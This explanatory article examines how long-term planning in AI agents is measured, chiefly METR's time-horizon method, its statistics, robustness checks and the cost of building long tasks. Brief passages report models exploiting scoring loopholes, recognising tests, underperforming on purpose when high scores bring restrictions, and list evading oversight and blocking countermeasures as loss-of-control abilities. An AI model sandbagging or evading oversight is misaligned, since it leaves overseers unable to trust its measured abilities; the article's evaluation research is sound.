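# Why Long-Term Planning in AI Systems Is Hard to Measure

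## What evaluations of long-term planning try to measure

Evaluations of long-term planning test whether an AI system can choose and revise its actions to achieve outcomes much later. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run them, often in the weeks before a company releases a new model. They use the results to judge how much work the model could take over and how much harm it could do.

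Suppose an AI system runs a small online shop for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, answers customers and signs contracts with suppliers, and at the end of the year the owner will know whether the shop made money. The evaluators have only two weeks. In real time they can watch less than 4% of the year, and it may take until the ninth month to see whether a supply contract signed on the third day was a good deal or a ruinous one. They therefore need a substitute for watching the whole year. They can grade the state of the shop after two weeks, run it in a simulation where a day passes in seconds, give the system shorter tasks and extrapolate, or ask experienced shopkeepers to read its plans. Each of these methods measures something somewhat different from whether the shop makes money over a real year.

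The system in this case is an *agent*, an AI model that acts through tools over many steps towards a goal. The *scaffold* is the software around the model. It supplies the tools (here a bank account, a stock ledger and an email address), a memory, and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model and prompts it for the next one. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this software the harness in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, and report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks with a better one. A test result therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, which makes it hard to assess the model alone. Evaluators rarely rely on a single task. They test each agent on the same *task suite*, a fixed collection of tasks, so that they can compare the results.

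### Three meanings of "long"

Running a shop for a year is a long task for an AI system in three ways: it replaces a lot of human labour, it takes many steps that depend on one another, and some of its effects take months to appear. Most published numbers measure the amount of human labour replaced.

*Task length* is the time a skilled human needs for a task, regardless of how long an AI agent takes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group in Berkeley, hires programmers and times them on its tasks. One task, speeding up a Python tool for testing trading strategies without breaking any of its functions, takes a human about eight hours. METR uses these times to estimate each AI agent's time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

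Chen and colleagues instead define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between its start and its completion. Tasks with many steps are hard because later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent may need to remember at step 400 what it decided at step 40, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. They distinguish the horizon from the amount of text a model can attend to at once and from whether information from one session is still available in another, two properties that researchers often confuse with it. A model with a short context can work through a task of many steps if a scaffold keeps summarising the progress so far.

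Delay is the calendar time between an action and the effect that shows whether the action was good, and a faster agent does not shorten it.

| Task | Human labour | Dependent steps | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate 20,000 unrelated product descriptions | About ten months, at five minutes each | Few, since each description stands alone | None |
| Solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten discs | About 17 minutes, at one move a second | 1,023 | None |
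| Choose a fixed or a variable price in a two-year supply contract | An hour | One or two | Two years |
| Run a shop for a year | A year | Thousands | Days to many months |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move starts from the position left by the previous one. An agent that solved the puzzle would show some ability to keep a long procedure straight. It could complete translations that would take a person most of a year and still show almost nothing about planning.

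Long-term planning, as defined above, depends on the delay between an action and its outcome, but the evidence about it is usually measured by how long tasks take people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts of research up to December 2025, concludes that AI systems struggle with long-term planning and with keeping a coherent strategy over many steps. Agents lose track of their progress as tasks grow, and even a pop-up advertisement can derail one. The report cites software tests in which the most capable systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. These results are decent evidence of how much work agents can do, and probably of how many steps they can manage. They are hardly evidence of how well agents handle delay, since tasks of this kind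 are, in Lee's description, self-contained and easy to verify. The two-hour figure also rose quickly. Lee reports that by April 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. That increase doesn't show whether agents had become any better at acting for the sake of outcomes months away.

### From a run to a claim about the world

Suppose the evaluators choose the simulation, and the agent finishes its simulated year with $40,000 in the bank. To tell the owner anything useful, they have to score that run, infer the agent's ability from the score, and predict from that ability what would happen in a real shop. Different things can go wrong at each step.

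A run contains thousands of actions, but its score may record only the final balance or a pass or fail. Evaluators have to decide what counts as success and how many runs to average, and a score in human hours also requires an estimate of how long people take to do the same task. If the suite has too few hard tasks, strong agents all get similar scores near the top. If the evaluators run out of time or money and stop a run early, they have scored a shorter task than the one they set. If a payment tool stops working in the simulated March, a sound strategy can fail, and the final balance looks the same as if the strategy had been foolish. Chen and colleagues find across the literature that a single verdict at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows.

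How well a score reflects ability depends on the test's *construct validity*, which is whether it measures the ability its makers claim. Bengio and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice tests, where a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut and so get an inflated score. In a simulated shop where customers buy everything at any price, an agent that always orders the maximum will score well without planning. Such shortcuts are the standing worry about simulations that compress months into hours, and the problem gets worse when an agent finds a loophole in the scoring or recognises that it is being tested. Scores can also understate ability. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

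*External validity* is whether a result holds outside the test, and the link from ability to effects depends on it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Although the study was not about planning, it shows that behaviour can change without a change in benchmark scores. The gap between test results and real-world behaviour is likely to be wider for long tasks. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces depend on other tasks and other people, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. He expects the abilities evaluators can measure to diverge from those people care about as agents take on tasks that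 last weeks or months.

An agent can have a real ability to plan over the long term and still have little effect. Its effect also depends on whether it tends to use the ability, what systems it can reach and what its owner permits it to do. Linking ability to effect is difficult for three reasons. Test tasks differ from real work. Uplift, the change in people's output from giving them an AI system, may take months to measure. A surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, may predict that outcome poorly.

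These errors can make a system look better or worse than it is. Bengio and colleagues find that tests in controlled settings often overstate how useful a system is in practice, while a model that underperforms on purpose looks less capable than it is. An evaluator cannot correct for both by lowering every score by the same percentage.

### Who needs the answer

AI companies need evaluations for their own safety policies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares several companies' practices, covers that year's versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Many of these policies contain if-then commitments, under which the company adds safeguards or restricts access if a model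 reaches a certain level of capability. Evaluations are needed to establish whether a model has reached that level. Governments also rely partly on evaluations for decisions about the release of models.

Long-term planning matters to both mainly because of the risk of loss of control. The 2026 Report defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities a system would need for this, including executing long-term plans, evading oversight and blocking countermeasures. Based on evidence from 2025, they judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long enough. That judgement rests largely on agents' failures on longer tasks, so the doubts about what those tasks measure apply to it too.

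A safety institute also needs different evidence than the shop's owner does. The owner wants an agent that succeeds nearly every time, while the institute wants to know whether the agent could succeed at all, given the best scaffold and a determined user. If the agent bankrupts the simulated shop, that failure is useful evidence for the owner but of little use to the institute. Results depend so heavily on the prompt and the test examples that, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system *cannot* do a dangerous task.

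Effects in the world are harder to evaluate than test performance. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), published alongside an update to the first International AI Safety Report, explains why. Real problems are more varied than test questions, and developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to those problems. Effects on productivity and revenue also take time to appear, and researchers then need more time to collect and analyse the data. The report's 2026 edition calls the difference between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap", and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that it needs closing promptly. Policymakers meanwhile face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma.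 If they act early they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, which takes longer when effects are delayed, the harm may come first.

The most detailed official demand for such tests comes from the EU. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), models that can do many kinds of task. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the Code's safety chapter the clearest account up to then of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

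An appendix in that chapter lists fourteen capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk, roughly the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced models. The seventh is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". Companies that sign the Code must consider these sources when they identify the risks a model poses. The Code also specifies four risks for every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Planning is not one of the four, and the entry on loss of control covers deception, self-replication and power-seeking but does not mention planning. A developer could plausibly follow the Code with a fairly limited test of planning.

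The European Commission's Code requires the tests that signatories run to produce results that are accurate within the test setting, reproducible, and externally valid. A developer can support external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. The Code has no separate heading for construct validity, but some of the checks it recommends, such as closely reading what the agent did in each run, would catch some construct validity errors. Signatories must try to draw out everything a model can do, and in most cases must also bring in independent external evaluators. The Code asks for enough computing power for "sufficiently long" runs but doesn't specify a length. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluators' work on most risks and methods, but that time has to cover designing, debugging and analyzing the tests as well as running them.

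## How task length is turned into a score

METR's time horizon reduces hundreds of test runs to a single length of time for each agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. METR times people on a suite of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human times. It has since enlarged the suite and corrected an error in the fitting, but the steps are the same.

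### Building and timing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Nearly all the others come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and a few are eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench. In a typical nine-minute task, the agent has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute one, it has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion from examples. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks that January. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat.

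Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current estimates, explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, translating the 20,000 product descriptions is a five-minute task, so METR's task length tracks dependent steps better than a count of working hours would. The measure still leaves out delay, because a program grades every task as soon as the run ends.

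METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in the relevant field, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For the original suite, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates how long it would take. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the enlarged suite whose lengths come from human attempts, which leaves 66 with estimates. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

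When several people succeed at a task, the task length is the *geometric mean* of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* times. If one programmer finishes in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

The people timed on these tasks are programmers who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a capable new hire two hours, and it might take much less time for someone who already knows the code.

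### Running the agent and fitting the curve

METR now runs the agent six times on each task, down from about eight in Kwa and colleagues' study. Each run has a token and time limit and counts as either a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR sets a pass mark. On HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target the human was trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that falls just short of the pass mark gets a zero, as does an agent that did nothing.

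METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

*p* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

- *p* is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task.
- *t* is the task length, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half.
- *β* is the slope. The larger it is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer.
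- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The task lengths are fixed, so METR only has to find the *h* and *β* that make the agent's successes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

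*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so this length is *h* / 4^(1/*β*).

### A worked example

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's figures from December 2025 for that model. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two points are enough to recover the slope:

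4 = (289 / 27)^*β*, so *β* = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585

For a task of 16 hours, or 960 minutes, the odds of success are (289 / 960)^0.585, or about 0.496. Dividing 0.496 by 1.496 gives a probability of 0.33, so METR's curve predicts that Opus 4.5 would succeed about one time in three. With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a third.

| Task length | Predicted success for Claude Opus 4.5 |
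|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 30 hours | 26% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 3% |

The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the predictions for a month and a year come only from extending the curve. They are not evidence that Opus 4.5 would succeed at about 3% of year-long projects.

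METR obtained the December figures with its original suite, and the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20. In January 2026, before the March correction to the fitting, it measured the model again with the enlarged suite and got 320 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, notes that the two versions of the suite share 155 tasks. This overlap makes the agreement between the two figures less reassuring.

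### What the score does not mean

Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and look fewer things up. Writing for METR in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, described the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI systems can replace with a 50% success rate.

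An owner also can't assume that a job is safe to hand over because it is shorter than the horizon. An agent fails half the time on jobs right at the horizon, and Kwa notes that some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives a task length of about 22 seconds at 98%, but that number isn't trustworthy. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no broken tasks among them. If even 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, every agent's 99% horizon could be zero. Doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't double how much work it automates, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complex and take people longer to fix.

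The "half the time" figure is also an average across tasks with very different success rates. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. The model succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across many AI models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so expected if the runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right probabilities. So if an agent fails at a job, simply running it again is unlikely to help much.

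An agent's success rate can fall with task length for more than one reason. Suppose Opus 4.5 had the same constant risk of failure on every task for each hour of human labour the task required. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, it would succeed at only 10% of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes. The fitted curve is much flatter, with 33% success at 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. One plausible reason is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, so the agent can manage some long ones and finds some short ones impossible. The risk may also change as the work proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that time-horizon curves cannot identify the risk of failure within a task, although repeated runs of the same task can. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a time horizon whether an agent becomes less reliable in the third week of a project.

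The meaning of a time horizon of several years is unclear. Kwa asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job with no feedback. METR's suite has no tasks in which the agent interacts with a person, so he concludes that the question has no right answer.

### How much the modelling choices matter

Several steps in this calculation could reasonably have been done differently. In a March research note, METR (2026) refitted its data under a range of alternatives. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, focused on the human times. Most of the alternatives move the 50% horizon by less than half, with some raising it and others lowering it.

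| Change to the method | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | 50% horizons rise 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Use the arithmetic mean of human times | Average times rise about 25% | METR, January 2026 |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls perhaps 25–40% | METR, March 2026 |
| Fit a different plausible curve | Recent 50% horizons fall by up to 35% | METR, March 2026 |
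| Use only unpublished tasks | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls 40%; most others move 5–10% | METR, March 2026 |
| Correct the regularisation error | Recent 50% horizons fall by up to 20% | METR, March 2026 |

**Failed human attempts.** In the original data, 286 of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, were successful, and METR used only those 286 to set task lengths. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours, so leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is. Kwa argues that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If he is right, treating every failure as a sign of a longer task would overcorrect, and the true bias is probably smaller than ErnestScribbler's figures.

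Task times also depend on who attempted which task. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger programmers, which would make those tasks look too short, and asked METR for the data. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and biased. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. A time horizon of five hours based on one group's times might be three hours based on another's.

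One very slow attempt raises a geometric mean much less than it raises an ordinary average. The geometric mean also suits a curve drawn against the logarithm of time, since taking it is the same as averaging the logarithms. The choice of mean is fairly harmless, because if every task length rose by 25%, every agent's horizon would also rise by 25% and comparisons between agents would stay the same.

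METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors this large, many of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than listed, and an agent that solves them gets credit for hours of work they don't require. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It considers the result very uncertain and could not rule out reductions from zero to 60% in the strongest models' horizons.

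**Two parameters determine the whole curve.** METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same *h* and *β* as the 50% horizon, so results at one end of the curve affect predictions at the other. In an example from the March note, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks. When an agent fails a few of them, the best fit is a flatter curve, which reaches 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. Removing those failures allows a steeper curve.

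The same effect complicates the figures for Opus 4.5. The Decoder took the wide gap between its two horizons to mean that the model does well mainly on longer tasks. That may be right, but some of the gap could come from occasional failures on easy tasks. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve if the task suite were large enough, but says METR's has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Fewer parameters may even work better. When METR tested each type of curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the agent's results on it, the most accurate type used a single slope for all AI models.

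An error in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fit from taking extreme values, made every curve METR fitted slightly too flat. The penalty applied to the square of *β*, which pulled every slope towards zero. A strong agent succeeds on most of the suite, so flattening its curve tends to move the 50% point towards longer tasks, while a weak agent's tends to move towards shorter ones. METR removed the penalty's effect on 3 March 2026. The December figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so the slope of 0.585 in the worked example is probably a little too low.

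Most of METR's alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons but kept them within the published confidence intervals. METR thinks the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped when METR excluded the published tasks, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5 on four of these. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. For most purposes, a 20% difference between two agents' horizons means very little, though a tenfold difference is much too large for these choices to explain.

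### Are equal multiples of time equal steps in ability?

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where going from three minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Readers may well assume that the two jumps are equally large gains in ability. METR makes the same assumption in its formula, where task length appears only as a logarithm. Making a task ten times longer therefore reduces the odds of success by the same factor, whatever its original length.

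Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced ln *t* in the formula with *f*(ln *t*), where *f* is a smooth curve that can bend but never slope downwards, and is the same for every AI model. The more detailed of their two statistical models also gives each task its own difficulty, estimated partly from which AI models solve it. In that model, *f* describes how difficulty for AI rises with human time. The model also allows for tasks in the same family being similar and repeated runs tending to agree.

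Over most of the range, *f* is close to the straight line that METR assumes, but between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat. This means that a 30-minute task in this suite is, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

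In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, a roughly 17-fold increase. Much of that increase lies in the flat region. Another 17-fold increase, from one hour to 17, would probably be a considerably larger gain in ability, even though it would look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that the flat region wasn't just a product of a more flexible curve by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Both their statistical models did better than a logistic fit with a shared slope on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are almost the same, so the reanalysis gives little reason to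 revise the horizons of recent models.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons were. METR may have measured general ability on its suite quite accurately but labelled the scale with minutes that are wrong in places. If so, equal distances on the chart represent roughly equal steps in ability, even though equal multiples of human time do not.

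The flat region could be specific to this suite. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative, that a single number can describe a task's difficulty, and that METR measured the human times well. The last assumption is doubtful given METR's estimates of the noise. The link between human time and difficulty can also be weaker for other kinds of work, as METR found with tasks that involve understanding video.

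There are no tasks longer than 30 hours from which to estimate *f*. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the approximately straight line should continue, and sketch a hypothetical curve that bends again beyond a day. Month-long tasks might be barely harder for an agent than week-long ones, or the difference might be far larger than the present slope implies. Until there are results from such tasks, an increase in the time horizon from a week to ten weeks represents an unknown increase in ability.

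## Why tests run out of long tasks

METR's suite stops at about 30 hours because longer tasks are slow and expensive to make. Someone has to design a problem that keeps a skilled person busy for weeks, write a program to grade the answer, and pay people to attempt it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that METR must now build much longer ones.

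### What one long task costs

Suppose METR wants a programming task that takes a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt would cost $8,000 or more. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR usually collects about four attempts per task, which would cost $32,000. About half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks have failed. If someone gives up in the third week, METR has paid for that work but still doesn't have a completion time for the task. Lee also doubts that METR could recruit enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

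The time this takes is also a problem. Even if all four people start on the same day, METR waits a month for the first result. If that result shows that the instructions were ambiguous, METR has to fix them and start again.

A designer may spend weeks finding a long task that is self-contained. Kwa notes in his post for METR that most jobs that take people months involve working with others. A programmer who spends a month building a stock system for a shop will ask the owner questions, show her an early version and change course if she dislikes it. To turn this job into a test, the designer has to write the owner's wishes into the instructions in advance, which removes the work of finding them out that helped make the job take a month.

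The designer also needs a program that can grade the result. METR acknowledges in its original paper, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions and leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. A program can fairly easily check whether a bug is gone. But a month-long task may have dozens of acceptable designs, and the grader has to accept all of them while rejecting those that only look finished. Kwa adds that AI companies train their models extensively on tasks a program can grade, so a test made of such tasks is likely to overstate the models' abilities. He thinks that to avoid this entirely, METR would more or less have to build more realistic training tasks than the companies do.

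Kwa, of METR, says the team did the least it could to get a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were both so expensive. METR's staff spent several researcher-years timing people on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and that set of times is still incomplete. They expect the difficulty of making and timing tasks to grow exponentially as the tasks get longer.

New tasks also go out of date quickly. Kwa explains that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage in a year or two. In the nine months after METR published its method, time horizons rose about sixfold. At that rate, the best agent's horizon would reach the length of a task three times as long in less than six months.

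METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the January expansion of the suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most of the 31 still have no recorded human completion times, and only five tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer. Kwa relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that if METR's staff consistently overestimate or underestimate how long the long tasks take, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

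### Why the error bars widen at the top

Scores on most benchmarks bunch together when the hard questions run out. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. METR's horizon has no maximum, but its confidence interval widens, mostly upwards, as an agent starts to solve the hardest tasks.

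A run gives METR the most information about an agent's horizon when the agent is about as likely to succeed as to fail. In METR's formula, the information one run provides about ln *h* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success. That product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.02 when *p* is 98%, so a run at 98% provides about a thirteenth as much information as a run at 50%.

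Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 98% of the time on the 82 tasks in the suite that are shorter than four minutes. By this calculation, those tasks together give about as precise an estimate of its horizon as six tasks of the right difficulty would. Even that assumes the fitted curve has the right shape so far from its midpoint.

The estimate therefore depends on a small number of long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 post by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that are estimated to be longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and it never solved the other five. The 15 tasks it did not solve reliably provide most of the evidence for its limit.

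METR calculates its intervals with a *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would change if the data had come out differently. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. Draw a new collection of task families at random from the existing ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same for the tasks within each family, and then for the runs of each task.
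3. Fit the curve again and record the horizon.
4. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval.

The suite has 79 task families. Any given family is missing from about 37% of the draws, and any given pair from about 13%. If nearly all of an agent's failures on long tasks come from two families, the draws missing both contain almost no such failures, and the curve METR fits to them gives a very long horizon. The interval excludes only the top 2.5% of results, so its upper end falls among these extreme values.

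The interval around METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 runs from about five hours to 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, which he remembered as 14 and a half hours, to something like eight or 20.

Even with this interval, a horizon of one hour, for example, would be very hard to reconcile with the data. Kwa also notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the individual horizons, because the models' results are correlated. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, every strong agent scores higher.

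METR calculates its intervals as if task lengths were exact, although most of the long ones are approximate. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals widened by only 14%. Adding more long tasks would therefore probably narrow the intervals more than timing more people on the existing tasks. An error shared by all the human times is more serious. If everyone METR timed had been unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

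By May 2026 METR could give only a lower bound for the strongest model it had tested. It put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". On the same day it warned, on its page of current estimates, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Beyond that point, even the longest tasks reveal little about an agent's horizon. If one agent had a true horizon of 50 hours and another had 500, and both had the slope calculated earlier for Opus 4.5, the first would pass about three of five 24-hour tasks and the second about four. The tenfold difference in horizon would produce only one extra pass, which could easily happen by luck.

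### Why high reliability is harder still to measure

A shop owner who gives an AI agent a month's work wants to know whether the agent fails one time in two or one time in a hundred. Evaluators need far more tasks to establish the lower rate, even if the agent never fails during the test.

If an agent's true failure rate is *q*, its chance of passing *n* independent tasks in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 passes without a failure are only just enough to support the claim that an agent fails at most 1% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. The same calculation gives the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect record on any other number of tasks.

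| Independent tasks passed, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 (as many as METR had of 16 hours or more) | 45% |
| 31 (as many as METR had of eight hours or more) | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Kwa asks for about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Running 50 tasks six times each would not be enough, because repeated runs of the same task mostly give the same result. If the tasks take 160 hours each, one successful human attempt at every task would take 48,000 hours, or 24 working years, and cost at least $2.4 million. Failed attempts would add to both.

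Broken tasks set a separate limit. If the grader rejected correct answers on three of the 300 tasks, an agent that never made a mistake would score 99%, and a single real failure would put it below that. METR's January revisions showed that such faults are common enough to matter.

Faults are also harder to find in long tasks. When a person completes a task, METR learns that it is possible and how long it takes. If no person has finished a 100-hour task and every agent fails it, the task may be very hard or broken. An evaluator who discards every task that no agent can pass will remove the broken tasks, but also the hard ones the suite most needs.

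Reliability is more practical to test when each question takes seconds. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts that checks whether a model answers correctly every time, including on slight variations. METR doesn't report 99% horizons even at short lengths. For today's agents, those horizons would fall on very short tasks, which METR says are harder to design and to time reliably.

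### MirrorCode

METR's first attempt at much longer tasks avoided some of these costs by using existing software. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced the benchmark, which METR funded and developed with the research institute Epoch AI. The agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI chose 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests that the agent never sees.

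When the task is to recreate an existing program, test designers don't have to invent a month-long problem, because other programmers already spent the time writing the original. Designers can also grade the new program by comparing its output with the original's, instead of deciding for themselves what counts as a good answer.

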